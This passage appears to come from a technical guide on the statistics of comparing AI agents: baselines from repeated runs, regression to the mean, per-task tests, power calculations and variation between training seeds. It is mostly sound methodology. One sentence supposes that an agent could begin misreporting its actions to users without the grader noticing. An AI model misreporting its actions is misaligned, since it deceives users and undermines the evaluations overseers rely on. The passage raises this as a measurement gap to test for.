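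Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, ran Qwen3-8B twice on 200 mathematics problems without training it between runs, taking one answer to each problem at temperature 0. In the second run, the model lost nine problems it had solved in the first and gained six it had failed. If they had trained the model between the runs, they might have concluded that training destroyed more ability than it added. When they instead took 128 answers per problem and ignored small movements around a 50% success rate, the same comparison gave one loss and no gains.

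Testers can't use one agent's baseline for another. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 5.4% of results changed between two runs of the same models, but the rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 10.9%. Measuring the baseline can also prevent a wrong conclusion. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that reordering the options in multiple-choice questions changed a closed model's answers about as often as asking again in the same order did. Without the repeated run, the model would have looked sensitive to the order.

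A baseline can also show that a change has a real effect. *Exact on Paper* (2026) compared answers that flipped after changes to the software running a model with answers that flipped after restarting it or reordering the same requests. With batch-invariant software, every restart and reordering passed the paper's test, but two settings that store numbers in 8 bits failed.

The percentages of prompts that improve or get worse after training are hard to interpret without a baseline. *KARL* (2026) sorted prompts by whether a search agent succeeded on all, some or none of 16 attempts, before and after reinforcement learning. Of the prompts it had solved only sometimes, 33.3% moved up to a perfect record, while 6.4% of those with a perfect record dropped to partial success. These percentages have different denominators, so they don't show that five prompts improved for every one that got worse.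 If the perfect group were about five times as large as the partial group, equal numbers of prompts would have moved each way, as they would for an unchanged agent. A single attempt after training scored as well as the best of eight before it, which is better evidence that the agent improved.

A baseline measured once is only an estimate. Xu and colleagues reran the untrained model on competition problems it had failed in all 128 attempts, and counted how many it then solved at least twice. In the first comparison, it solved none of the 25 problems that often. Across 110 comparisons between 11 evaluations of the same model, the rate was 5.8%. Four evaluations were too few to give a stable rate, but nine kept it within 2 percentage points.

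These repeats don't always require extra runs. A study that compares several training methods usually evaluates the untrained model at the start of each, and each of these evaluations is another repeat. A tester with 20 trials of the old agent can also split them into two sets of ten. This gives a baseline for ten trials per task, but if all 20 trials ran on the same day, the baseline won't include differences between days.

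### Regression to the mean

Developers look first at the tasks that the old agent failed. The new agent will tend to do better on those tasks even if it is no better than the old one overall. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Cases chosen for an extreme result usually give a less extreme one the next time.

In the example with *p* = 0.9 and three trials, about 27 of the 100 tasks have at least one failure. Because the tester picked these tasks for their failures, the agent's success rate on them is 63% in the first set of trials and 90% in the second. A developer who had trained the agent on those 27 tasks could claim a gain of 27 points. Success on the other 73 tasks falls from 100% to 90%, which could be mistaken for forgetting.

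Among Renor's first 48 tasks, the agent failed five in its first run without the reminder but solved them with it. In its second run without the reminder, it solved all five.

Choosing the winner separately for each task creates the same problem. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran six configurations of a coding agent once each on 70 tasks. All six solved 25 of the tasks, none solved another 20, and some but not all solved the remaining 25. Some of these successes were lucky, so sending each task to a configuration that solved it wouldn't reliably give 50 successes again. With only one run per configuration, we can't tell how many were lucky.

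The remedy is to choose the tasks using one set of trials, then measure the change using fresh trials of both agents. In the example, the old agent and an equally good new one would then both succeed 90% of the time on the 27 chosen tasks, so the false gain of 27 points would disappear. A tester who already has six trials per task from the old agent can use three to choose the tasks and the other three to measure that agent's success rate.

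Newly failed tasks also need more trials before anyone looks for a cause. Of the 20 tasks in the example that lost a perfect record by chance, about 15 would pass all of three more trials.

### A test for real movement

A tester can check for real movement without identifying the tasks that moved. Chance makes the observed changes in success rate differ from task to task, and the success counts show by how much. Any variation beyond that comes from changes in the success probabilities themselves:

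real variance = variance of the observed changes − (q_old + q_new)/n.

*q* is each agent's trial noise, estimated from its success counts as before. The remainder is *w* from the previous section. Each agent needs at least two trials per task.

In the ten-task comparison from the previous section, the observed changes have a variance of 0.120, of which trial noise accounts for (0.09 + 0.07)/5 = 0.032. The remaining 0.088 has a square root of 0.30, so the real changes typically lie about 30 points above or below the average gain of 18 points.

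A remainder near zero means that the success probabilities all changed by about the same amount. The average difference shows that amount, which may be zero. On a small benchmark, a remainder near zero may also mean that there is too little data to detect the movement, and the estimated remainder can be negative.

A large remainder means training affected some tasks more than others. If the average has hardly changed, real gains and losses must have cancelled out, so failures have moved. If the average has risen, there may be no losses. For example, training that adds 40 points on half the tasks and nothing on the rest also leaves a large remainder.

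To check whether results changed more than they would by chance, the tester can pool each task's old and new trials, randomly split them into two equal sets, and recalculate the changes. In the ten-task example, the squared changes in the success counts add up to 35. Random splits give an average of 11 and reach 35 only 0.6% of the time, so at least some success probabilities changed. Squaring ignores direction, so this test can detect gains and losses that cancel in the average. An overall improvement can also produce a significant result, so such a result doesn't by itself show that failures moved.

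These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that conditions don't change. The same-agent comparison helps check this, because two sets of trials from the old agent should leave a remainder close to zero.

### Finding the tasks that changed

Identifying which individual tasks changed takes much more data. The usual method is Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that randomly dividing a task's trials between the two versions would split the successes at least as unevenly as observed. With three trials per version, even a change from no successes to three has a p-value of 0.10, so no task can reach significance at the usual 0.05 level.

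Testing hundreds of tasks also produces many false alarms. The Holm correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. This suits a claim about a particular critical task, but it's stricter than necessary for a list of tasks to investigate.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged tasks that are false alarms. The tester sorts the *M* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank *r* at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × *r*/*M*. The tester then counts every task up to that rank as changed.

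Even this procedure finds little when there are few trials. With five trials per version, a change from 0 of 5 to 5 of 5 has a p-value of 0.008. On a 500-task benchmark, at least 80 tasks would have to reverse completely before the procedure flagged any. The variance test can find movement with fewer trials because it combines evidence from all the tasks.

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) collected enough data to identify changes on individual questions. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They found both reliable gains and reliable losses in all nine comparisons, four of which appear below.

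| Versions and test | Change in average | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5, mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5, following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol, following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol, knowledge | +3.8 points | 10.8% | 4.8% |

When Xu and Wu randomly swapped the version labels within each question 1,000 times, the 95th percentile of the share of reliable changes was 0.0% in every comparison. Trial noise is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this test doesn't rule out changes in the service. They collected all the answers from one version before starting on the next, over two weeks, so a change in the service during that time would look like a difference between models. Repeating GPT-5.4 at the end would have tested for this.

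Their data also show that single answers are unreliable. They drew one answer per question from each version, and the result flipped in 396 cases across the nine comparisons. Only 207 of these flips matched a reliable change in the same direction, and 18 went in the opposite direction to a reliable change. The single answers missed more than half of the 457 reliable changes. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) found similar changes in both directions in smaller open-weight models, where 21% of questions reliably changed after a minor update and 28% after a new generation.

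Training can raise a model's average accuracy while making it fail many problems it used to solve. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own correct solutions, a method called STaR. Its average accuracy on 1,163 mathematics problems rose by 5.6 points, but 106 problems went from solved to unsolved. Re-evaluating the untrained model the same number of times typically produced eight such losses. Between evaluations of the untrained model, no problem's success rate changed by more than 23 points, but after training, the rate fell by more than that on 58 of the 106 problems. The researchers chose problems that the model could solve only some of the time, so the proportion of losses would probably be lower on an ordinary benchmark.

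### A fine-tuned model on 507 business tasks

Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Their comparison shows how much a reader can conclude from summary counts. It covers all 507 tasks in Li and colleagues' benchmark and includes the banking-support results in the first section. For each task, they calculated a 95% interval for the change in success rate. The bottom row of the table combines their figures for the five scenarios.

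| Scenario | Tasks | Average gain | Improved | Worse | Unchanged | Interval excludes zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel booking | 104 | 9.3 points | 62 | 24 | 18 | 35 |
| Car insurance | 100 | 8.6 points | 58 | 28 | 14 | 32 |
| Consulting support | 101 | 8.8 points | 57 | 30 | 14 | 41 |
| Online retail | 98 | 3.9 points | 45 | 16 | 37 | 10 |
| Banking support | 104 | 14.5 points | 69 | 28 | 7 | 46 |
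| All | 507 | 9.1 points | 291 | 126 | 90 | 164 |

The average gain is real. Trial noise gives it a standard error of about half a point. Even if the true changes on individual tasks typically differed from the average by 30 points, the standard error of the average gain as an estimate for other tasks of the same kind would be about 1.4 points.

Success rates also really changed on many individual tasks. Of the 507 intervals, 164 exclude zero, while about 25 would do so by chance at the nominal rate. The intervals use a normal approximation that is imprecise with 20 trials, and for an unchanged agent with *p* = 0.5 they exclude zero about 8% of the time. Even if that rate applied to every task, chance would produce only about 41 false alarms. The evidence is much weaker for retail, where 10 of 98 intervals exclude zero and chance alone could account for between five and eight.

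The paper doesn't report how many of the 164 changes were improvements. At least 38 must have been, because only 126 tasks got worse, but the rest could include many real losses or almost none. Tasks with an unchanged success probability rise and fall equally often, so if all 126 declines were due to chance, we would expect about 126 chance improvements as well. The training would then account for the other 165 of the 291 improvements.

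For pass@5 and pass@20, the 95% intervals for the average change include zero. The pass^k estimates were higher after training, but the paper gives no interval for the increase. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve, without substantially expanding the range of tasks it could solve at all.

The higher success rate suggests that the model became more dependable overall, but the evidence about the range of problems it can solve is weaker. According to Li and colleagues, the original model's pass@20 was already 89.35%, so it could have risen by at most 11 points. A small change in pass@20 may also hide gains and losses that cancel out. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found this with pass@256, where training made some previously unsolved problems solvable while the model lost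 the ability to solve others.

Solving a task for the first time does not necessarily mean an agent has gained a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines capability expansion as solving a problem that the original agent could not solve with any number of attempts. Twenty failures can't establish that the original agent would never succeed. On 35 tasks, the Qwen model failed all 20 trials both before and after training.

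The published counts therefore support a claim of higher average success, but not the full robustness claim that the model fails less often without getting worse at other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu could test the robustness claim further without new trials. They could apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, report gains and losses separately, estimate the real variance of the changes, and split the original model's trials in half to get a same-agent baseline.

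### Failures outside the benchmark

Training may also break tasks that the benchmark doesn't include. Suppose it breaks 1% of the tasks that users bring. A random sample of 100 tasks has a 37% chance of containing none of the broken ones, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. These figures are too optimistic for most benchmarks, which are not random samples of what users do. Developers often train agents on tasks similar to those in the benchmark, so losses may be more common elsewhere.

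A failure can also move to a part of the task that the grader ignores. On most of the business tasks, for example, an agent could start misreporting its actions to users without lowering its score. The reported change also depends on how strict the grader is. On the instruction-following test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict grading. When Xu and Wu used a version of the grader that tolerates formatting differences, the gap was 0.04 points. The loss matters to someone whose software needs the exact format but hardly affects someone reading the answers.

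A developer can look for hidden losses by running both agents on tasks unlike those used in training, preferably including a random sample of real requests, and having people check some of the results. These tests also need enough tasks and a same-agent baseline. When Xu and colleagues used 10 prompts to check whether self-training had made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, refusals appeared to fall by 10 points. The drop disappeared with 50 prompts, but they could still rule out only changes larger than about 11 points.

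## How many runs a claimed gain needs

On the 500-task coding benchmark that Bjarnason and colleagues studied, a tester needs about nine runs of each agent to detect a 2-point gain reliably, and 36 to detect a 1-point gain. The number of runs grows with the square of the noise and falls with the square of the gain, so halving the gain quadruples the runs needed. The number differs for other benchmarks, and a tester can estimate it from a small pilot.

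### From noise to a number of runs

Suppose a tester runs each of two agents *n* times on the same benchmark, and the score of a single run has a standard deviation of σ. The average of *n* runs has a variance of σ²/n. The difference between the two agents' averages has twice that variance, so its standard error is σ√(2/n).

The difference is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gain δ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push the observed gain below the threshold half the time, and the power would be only 50%. An estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value 20% of the time. For 80% power, the true gain therefore has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors in all. Setting δ equal to (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n) and solving for *n* gives

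n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ².

The constants multiply to 15.7, so 16σ²/δ² is a convenient approximation. With σ = 1.5 points and δ = 2 points, the formula gives 8.8, which rounds up to nine runs of each agent. Bjarnason and colleagues used the formula to calculate the numbers below, taking the lowest, median and highest standard deviations from their own experiments.

| True gain | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
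|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Stricter standards require more runs. At the median standard deviation, detecting a 2-point gain takes 14 runs of each agent at the 1% significance level, or 15 at the 5% level with 95% power.

### What the table leaves out

These numbers apply only to that benchmark, and even there a 1-point gain can take from 8 to 51 runs, depending on the agent. The number of runs also depends on the size of the benchmark. With 100 tasks of the same mix, σ would be about 3.4 points, and a 2-point gain would take 45 runs. That is 4,500 trials per agent, the same as nine runs of 500 tasks. For a claim about a fixed set of tasks, each agent needs about 15.7*q*/δ² trials in total, whatever the number of tasks, where *q* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the tasks and δ is the gain expressed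 as a fraction.

The smallest entries are too low because the formula treats σ as known. One run of each agent gives no estimate of the spread between runs, and two runs of each give a very poor one. With two runs of each, a *t* test on the four totals needs a threshold of 4.30 standard errors instead of 1.96. Its power to detect a 5-point gain with σ = 1.5 is about 45%, compared with 92% if σ were known. A tester with only two runs of each agent should estimate the noise from the results on each task, which are far more informative than the totals.

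The bootstrap doesn't solve the problem of having few runs. Jarmak cites reinforcement learning experiments by Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer in which a bootstrap test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate had an actual rate of about 10% with fewer than ten runs.

The table also does not pair results by task. This makes little difference if the claim is about these 500 tasks, because both agents attempt all of them and the difference in totals already cancels out their difficulty. A claim about other coding tasks is harder to support, because the gain may vary from task to task. If the true gains on individual tasks typically lie 20 points above or below the average gain, that variation alone contributes a standard error of 0.9 points. Even with unlimited runs, the tester could then reliably detect only gains of 2.5 points or more.

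### One task, repeated 52 times

A team that wants an agent for a single job needs a different calculation. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also tested three of the agents with a larger model on the flight-delay task, again running each one 52 times. The table shows how many runs each configuration would need based on their results, using the 16σ²/δ² approximation and a standard deviation of 0.0104.

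| Comparison | Observed gap in score | Gap in standard deviations | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model against smaller | 0.0091 | 0.9 | 21 |
| Best agent against worst, larger model | 0.0067 | 0.6 | 39 |
| Best agent against worst, smaller model | 0.0039 | 0.4 | 113 |

The larger model's advantage was 7.1 standard errors from zero, so it was almost certainly real under the conditions tested. Yet the smaller model would win 28% of comparisons of one run each. When the researchers compared three-run averages for pairings on the same model, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws.

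These numbers are higher than the nine runs needed for a 2-point gain on the coding benchmark, but each run of that benchmark averages out luck over 500 trials, while each run of the flight-delay task is a single trial. The single-task comparison needs far fewer trials in total, at 21 per configuration compared with 4,500.

The flight-delay comparison needs fewer runs because the gap between the models is large compared with the variation between trials, and because a continuous score carries more information than a pass or a fail. For a task graded pass or fail, detecting an increase in the success probability from 80% to 90% takes 196 trials of each agent. The 21 flight-delay runs compare the models only on that task, though, and a 500-task average is little evidence of which model is better at it.

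The number of runs needed also depends on the test data. When the researchers tested the finished programs on flights from the following year, the larger model's advantage shrank to 0.44 standard deviations, which would take about 82 runs of each model to detect. They warn that they picked the widest gaps after seeing the results, so a typical pair would need more runs. Someone planning a new comparison should base the number of runs on the smallest gain that would change the decision. Jarmak recommends writing that gain down before the results arrive, so that nobody can redefine success to fit the observed difference.

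Getting a good program takes far fewer attempts. Keeping the best of three, after rejecting any that broke the rules, raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as using the larger model did.

### Detecting a gain in pass^k

A small increase in the success probability *p* produces a much larger increase in pass^k, so an improvement might seem easier to detect with pass^k. If *p* rises from 0.90 to 0.95 on every task, average success rises by 5 points, while pass^4 rises by almost 16 points, from 66% to 81%.

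The estimate of pass^4 is also noisier than the observed success rate. With four trials per task, the estimate for a task is 1 if all four succeed and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 0.226 for the old agent and 0.151 for the new one, compared with 0.023 and 0.012 for the observed success rate. The gain in pass^4 is about three times as large as the gain in average success, but its standard error is slightly more than three times as large. The table shows how many tasks each measure needs for 80% power, using the variance formula for pass^k from the section on error bars.

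| Trials per task | Tasks needed, average success | Tasks needed, pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 108 | 118 |
| 8 | 54 | 55 |
| 16 | 27 | 27 |

With four trials per task, pass^4 needs slightly more tasks than average success to detect a gain, because it counts three successes the same as none. Running more than *k* trials recovers most of that lost information, and by 16 trials the two measures are equally sensitive. When the number of trials equals *k*, the gap in tasks needed widens as *k* grows. With eight trials per task, pass^8 rises from 43% to 66%, but detecting that gain takes 68 tasks, compared with 54 for average success.

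These calculations assume that every task improves by the same amount. If failures instead become concentrated in fewer tasks while average success stays the same, pass^k still rises, and enough trials will detect that gain.

Statistical modelling can sometimes replace extra trials when *k* is large. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) estimate how success probabilities are distributed across a benchmark by fitting a mixture of up to four Beta distributions to the success counts. They can then calculate pass^k for any *k* from the fitted distribution. They tested the method on mathematics and science questions with 80 recorded trials each, using all 80 as the reference. With ten trials per question, their estimate of pass^60 was off by 4.9 points on average, compared with 12.0 points for the plug-in estimate, which needed about 30 trials to do as well.

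The saving comes from assuming a shape for the distribution of success probabilities, and it disappears when a tester has enough trials for a direct estimate. Tironi and colleagues found the unbiased formula more accurate than their model whenever there were at least *k* trials, and they recommend it in those cases. The model also can't make up for a shortage of tasks. Its 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide with 30 questions and five trials of each. The study did not include agents, whose success probabilities may follow a different distribution.

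### More tasks or more trials

Milletarì and Kundu show that extra trials don't reduce task noise, which supports adding tasks instead. Wang finds that trial noise is usually the larger part of the noise in a paired comparison, so there is also a case for averaging more trials. Which approach is better depends on the costs of tasks and trials.

As before, let *w* be the variance across tasks of the difference between two agents' success probabilities. Let *Q* be the sum of their trial noise, q_A + q_B. The difference between their scores then has variance (w + Q/n)/M.

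If tasks cost nothing to prepare and the budget allows *T* trials per agent, then *M* = *T*/*n* and the variance becomes (wn + Q)/T, which is smallest when *n* is 1. Trying a new task is then always better than repeating an old one, provided that the claim is about tasks of that kind in general.

Tasks are rarely free, because someone has to write each one, build its environment and check its grader. Let *a* be the cost of preparing one task, and *b* the cost of one trial by each agent. A benchmark then costs M(a + bn), and for a fixed budget the variance is proportional to

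(w + Q/n)(a + bn) = wa + Qb + wbn + Qa/n.

Only the last two terms depend on *n*. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

n = √((a/b) × (Q/w)).

The best number of trials per task therefore rises as tasks cost more relative to trials, and as trial noise grows relative to task noise. The table gives examples for two values of Q/w. The first is close to the value for the ten-task comparison in the section on comparing agents. The second comes from the two closely related training runs on SWE-bench Verified that Wang analysed.

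| Cost of a task, in pairs of trials | Q/w = 2 | Q/w = 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 4 | 19 |
| 100 | 14 | 60 |

A tester comparing unrelated agents on tasks that are easy to produce should add tasks first, while a developer comparing two versions of one agent on carefully built tasks should run many trials of each task. The exact number of trials isn't critical, since using half or twice the best *n* increases the variance by at most 12.5% for the same budget.

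Jarmak describes a worked example from Miller's paper on error bars, where sampling more answers per question reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. Getting the same reduction without the extra answers would have taken about three times as many questions.

The formula does not apply if the claim is only about the benchmark's own tasks or if nobody can add more tasks, because the only choice then is how many trials to run. If the main measure is pass^k, *n* should be well above *k* regardless of the formula, even when tasks are easy to add.

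### Why a study shouldn't stop at the first significant result

Suppose a tester compares two equally good agents, finds no significant difference, adds more runs, and checks again. Each check is another opportunity for a significant result to occur by chance. If the tester uses the 5% level every time and adds the same number of runs between checks, the probability of at least one false alarm is 8% after two checks, 14% after five and 25% after twenty. If the tester keeps checking indefinitely, a false alarm is certain.

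Stopping early also exaggerates real gains, because the tester tends to stop when luck has pushed the difference up. Jarmak warns of a similar problem when researchers choose which run to report after seeing all the results.

Bayesian methods can still produce false alarms. The project page for *Don’t Pass@𝑘* (2025) suggests naming a winner when the difference between two agents exceeds a threshold such as 1.645 standard errors, which it describes as approximately 95% confidence. The difference between two equally good agents would exceed that threshold about 10% of the time in a single check, because either agent could come out ahead, and more often if the tester kept checking as trials came in.

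A tester who wants to check the results early can use a group-sequential test, which sets a stricter threshold for the early checks. In the O'Brien–Fleming design with two checks, the difference must exceed 2.80 standard errors halfway through, or 1.98 at the end. The overall false-alarm rate stays at 5%, and the maximum number of trials rises by about 1%. The tester must fix the number of checks and their thresholds in advance.

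The sequential probability ratio test lets a team check the results after every trial. Suppose the team wants to deploy an agent on one task if its success probability is 95%, but not if it is only 80%. The team starts with a ratio of 1 and multiplies it by 0.95/0.80 (1.19) after each success and by 0.05/0.20 (0.25) after each failure. It accepts the agent if the ratio reaches 16 and rejects it if the ratio falls to 0.21. These limits keep the chance of accepting an 80% agent near 5% and the chance of rejecting a 95% agent near or below 20%.

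Seventeen successes in a row are enough to accept the agent, and two failures among the first nine trials are enough to reject it. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would take 30 trials and require at least 28 successes. The sequential test takes about 25 trials on average if the agent's success probability is 95%, and about 14 if it is 80%. It therefore saves the most trials when the agent is bad, but an individual test can run well past 30. It assumes that trials are independent, so a run of failures during an outage could lead the team to reject a good agent.

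*OptPO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian version of this test to save computation while a model adapts to new questions. It stops generating answers once the model's own answers show a clear consensus. Consensus does not measure correctness, so this stopping rule would be unsuitable for comparing agents.

### Putting trials where outcomes vary

If an agent always succeeds on a task, its results there don't vary between trials, so repeating that task many times is wasteful. For a claim about the average over the benchmark's own tasks, the most efficient plan gives each task a number of trials proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the agent's true success probability on that task. In the four-task example, a tester who knew these probabilities would run only tasks B and C and get the same precision with half the trials.

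On a real benchmark the tester doesn't know *p*, and a perfect record over a few trials doesn't show that a task is free of noise. A sensible compromise is to run a few trials of every task, then give more to the tasks with mixed results and some to the rest. When comparing two agents, the tester should base the allocation on the noise of both and run each agent the same number of times on a given task. The final score has to average the tasks' success rates with equal weight, because pooling the trials would give the erratic tasks more influence.

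If the first trials determine how many more to run, including them in the score can bias it. Suppose a tester runs a task once and accepts the result if the agent succeeds, but runs a second trial if it fails and averages the two. An agent with a true success rate of 0.5 would score 0.625 on average. The tester can avoid this bias by using the first trials only to decide how many more each task gets, and calculating the score from the later trials alone.

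Nguyen et al. (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply a similar idea to training. Their method predicts each prompt's success probability from recent attempts, converts it to a variance, and uses the variances to divide a fixed computing budget among the prompts. They report better performance on several benchmarks than with equal allocation. The result doesn't show that the method would work for evaluation, because a test score has to be accurate, while training can tolerate some bias in the choice of prompts if the model improves.

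Other methods choose which tasks to run, but the studies that Tironi and colleagues review give mixed evidence on them. Zhang and colleagues found that such methods rarely beat a random sample for models stronger than those used to develop the methods. Cordero Encinar and colleagues found that a Bayesian method could beat a random sample and could also decide how many tasks to run. A random sample is the safer choice when the new agent may succeed on quite different tasks than earlier agents did.

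### A plan for detecting a 3-point gain on 200 tasks

Suppose a developer has a benchmark of 200 tasks and would replace an old agent with a new one if average success rose by at least 3 points. The primary claim is about these 200 tasks, and the developer wants 80% power at the 5% significance level.

The developer first needs a pilot to measure the noise. Jarmak cites Colas and colleagues' recommendation of at least 20 pilot runs, but that applies when only run totals are available. With results for each task, three trials of every task by each agent are enough here, or 1,200 trials in all. The developer should alternate between the agents and have the software report the noise but hide the difference in average success. The pilot trials can then count towards the final result, because nobody has used the size of the gain to decide how many more trials to run.

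Say the pilot gives *q* = 0.11 for each agent, about the same as on the coding benchmark. The standard deviation of a single run is then √(0.11/200), or 2.35 points. The formula gives 15.7 × 2.35²/3² = 9.6, so the developer needs ten trials per task. However, the 95% interval for *q* extends to about 0.13, which would require 12 trials, so the developer plans for 12 trials of each task by each agent, or 4,800 in total.

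The table shows the power to detect a true gain of 3 points. The last column assumes that *w* is 0.03, so gains on individual tasks typically differ from the average by about 17 points.

| Trials per task, each agent | Standard error on these tasks | Power, these 200 tasks | Power, similar tasks in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 points | 15% | 14% |
| 3 | 1.9 points | 35% | 26% |
| 6 | 1.4 points | 60% | 38% |
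| 12 | 1.0 points | 88% | 49% |
| 24 | 0.7 points | 99% | 57% |

With one run of each agent, the observed gain would have to reach 6.5 points to be significant, more than twice the true gain. Twelve trials per task are enough for the claim about these tasks but not for the claim about similar tasks in general, where even unlimited trials would raise the power to only 69%. Reaching 80% power with 12 trials per task would take 422 tasks. Twelve is the best number of trials if preparing a task costs as much as about 20 pairs of trials. The pilot measures *w* poorly, and its value could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.06, so the developer should estimate it again from the full data before ordering more tasks.

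The developer also plans one early check after six trials per task, using the O'Brien–Fleming thresholds. The study has about a 28% chance of stopping at that check if the true gain is 3 points, and about a 95% chance if the gain is 6 points. Stopping then saves half the trials.

To support a claim of robustness, the developer requires pass^4 to improve as well as average success. In the worst case, where every task has the success probability that produces the most noise, 12 trials per task would give 80% power to detect a gain of 7.4 points in pass^4. The detectable gain should be smaller in practice, because the agents will succeed or fail consistently on many of the tasks. Since these trials compare two particular agents, a claim about the method that trained the new one would also need several training runs.

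Suppose the final result is a gain of 1.5 points with a standard error of 0.96. The 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 3.4 points, so the developer has not shown that the new agent is better but can't rule out a 3-point gain. Calculating the study's power from the observed 1.5 points wouldn't help. Jarmak points out that this is circular, because a small observed difference always produces a low estimate of power. The developer can report the interval and keep the old agent, or plan a new study with more trials and its own false-alarm rate.

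## When the claim is about a training method

The 200-task plan in the previous section compares two particular agents, so it can't support a claim about the method that trained the new one. A thousand more trials of the new agent would measure its success rate more precisely, but not how much another agent trained by the same method would differ from it.

### A term for training runs

Let τ² be the variance in true average success on the benchmark between agents trained by the same method, and let *S* be the number of training runs. If every trained agent attempts each of the *M* tasks *n* times, the method's average score has

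variance = τ²/S + q/(SMn).

This formula applies to a claim about the benchmark's own tasks. For a claim about similar tasks, the formula gains the term v/M, where *v* is the variance across tasks of each task's success probability, after averaging that probability over the method's agents. On a given benchmark, only more training runs shrink τ²/S.

Suppose τ is 2 percentage points. With the plan's 200 tasks, 12 trials per task and *q* = 0.11, trial noise gives one agent's score a standard error of 0.7 points. The same score has a standard error of 2.1 points as an estimate of the method's average performance, and unlimited trials would reduce that only to 2.0. If the developer instead trained three agents and ran each four times per task, their average score would have a standard error of 1.3 points for the same total number of trials.

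A test that ignores τ often finds a difference between training methods when there is none. If the developer trained two agents by the same method and compared them with 12 trials per task, the test would use a standard error of 0.96 points, but the agents' scores would typically differ by about 3.0 points, so the difference would be significant 53% of the time. The agents themselves would usually differ, but not because of the training method. When τ² is added to the power formula, detecting a 3-point gain takes eight training runs of each method.

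Testers should compute pass^k for each trained agent and then average over agents. Suppose 60% of training runs produce an agent that always succeeds at a task and the rest produce one that never does. Someone who deploys one of these agents has a 60% chance of getting eight successes in a row. A tester who pooled the trials would instead treat the method as a single agent with *p* = 0.6 and calculate a pass^8 below 2%.

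### Seeds in reinforcement learning

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by rewarding successful behaviour, met this problem before language-model agents existed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with the same settings and ten different seeds, then averaged the results in two groups of five. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), the two averages looked like the results of different methods. Every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did their own. They recommended averaging over many seeds unless choosing a seed is part of the algorithm.

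In 2021, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues showed that comparisons based on a few training runs per task were unreliable. *Identical Runs, Different Results* recounts that the recommended practice then became reporting interval estimates and averages that resist outliers. One such average is the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores.

Several recent papers on training language models report the standard deviation across three training runs. It was at most 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter coding model in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) and below 1.6 points for the research agents in *DAGent* (2026). In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where coding agents train a small language model, the standard deviation was mostly between 1 and 3 points but reached 6.9 on one test. These figures include some trial noise as well as differences between the trained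 models.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found a larger spread after they had drawn conclusions from single runs. They were fine-tuning models to reason in Greek and built five new sets of training data to raise accuracy. When they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was wider than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions.

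Three training runs can reveal a problem like this but are too few to measure it precisely. In the Greek experiment, the estimated standard deviation was 4.4 points, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 2.3 to 27.7. Three runs can also agree by luck. *CRAX* (2026), a reinforcement learning benchmark, compared results from 3 and 20 seeds. On two tasks, the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds because the first three had happened to agree. On most of its tasks, however, using more than five seeds added little.

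Consistent wins across a few training runs are also weak evidence that one method is better. *PRIOR* (2026) compared two starting points for training a model that answers questions about images with the help of tools. One starting point led in all three training runs, averaging 69.6% against 67.5%. If the two were equally good, one of them would still lead in all three runs 25% of the time. A *t* test that allows for unequal variances gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the gain is plausible, but three runs aren't enough to establish it.

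### Five attempts to teach an agent one click

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, report the most extreme variation. They worked with Holo3, a 35-billion-parameter model that operates a computer from screenshots, one action at a time. The model had to search a copy of the job site Indeed with the "Remote" filter on, but it never clicked the filter because it wrongly treated the filter as already on.

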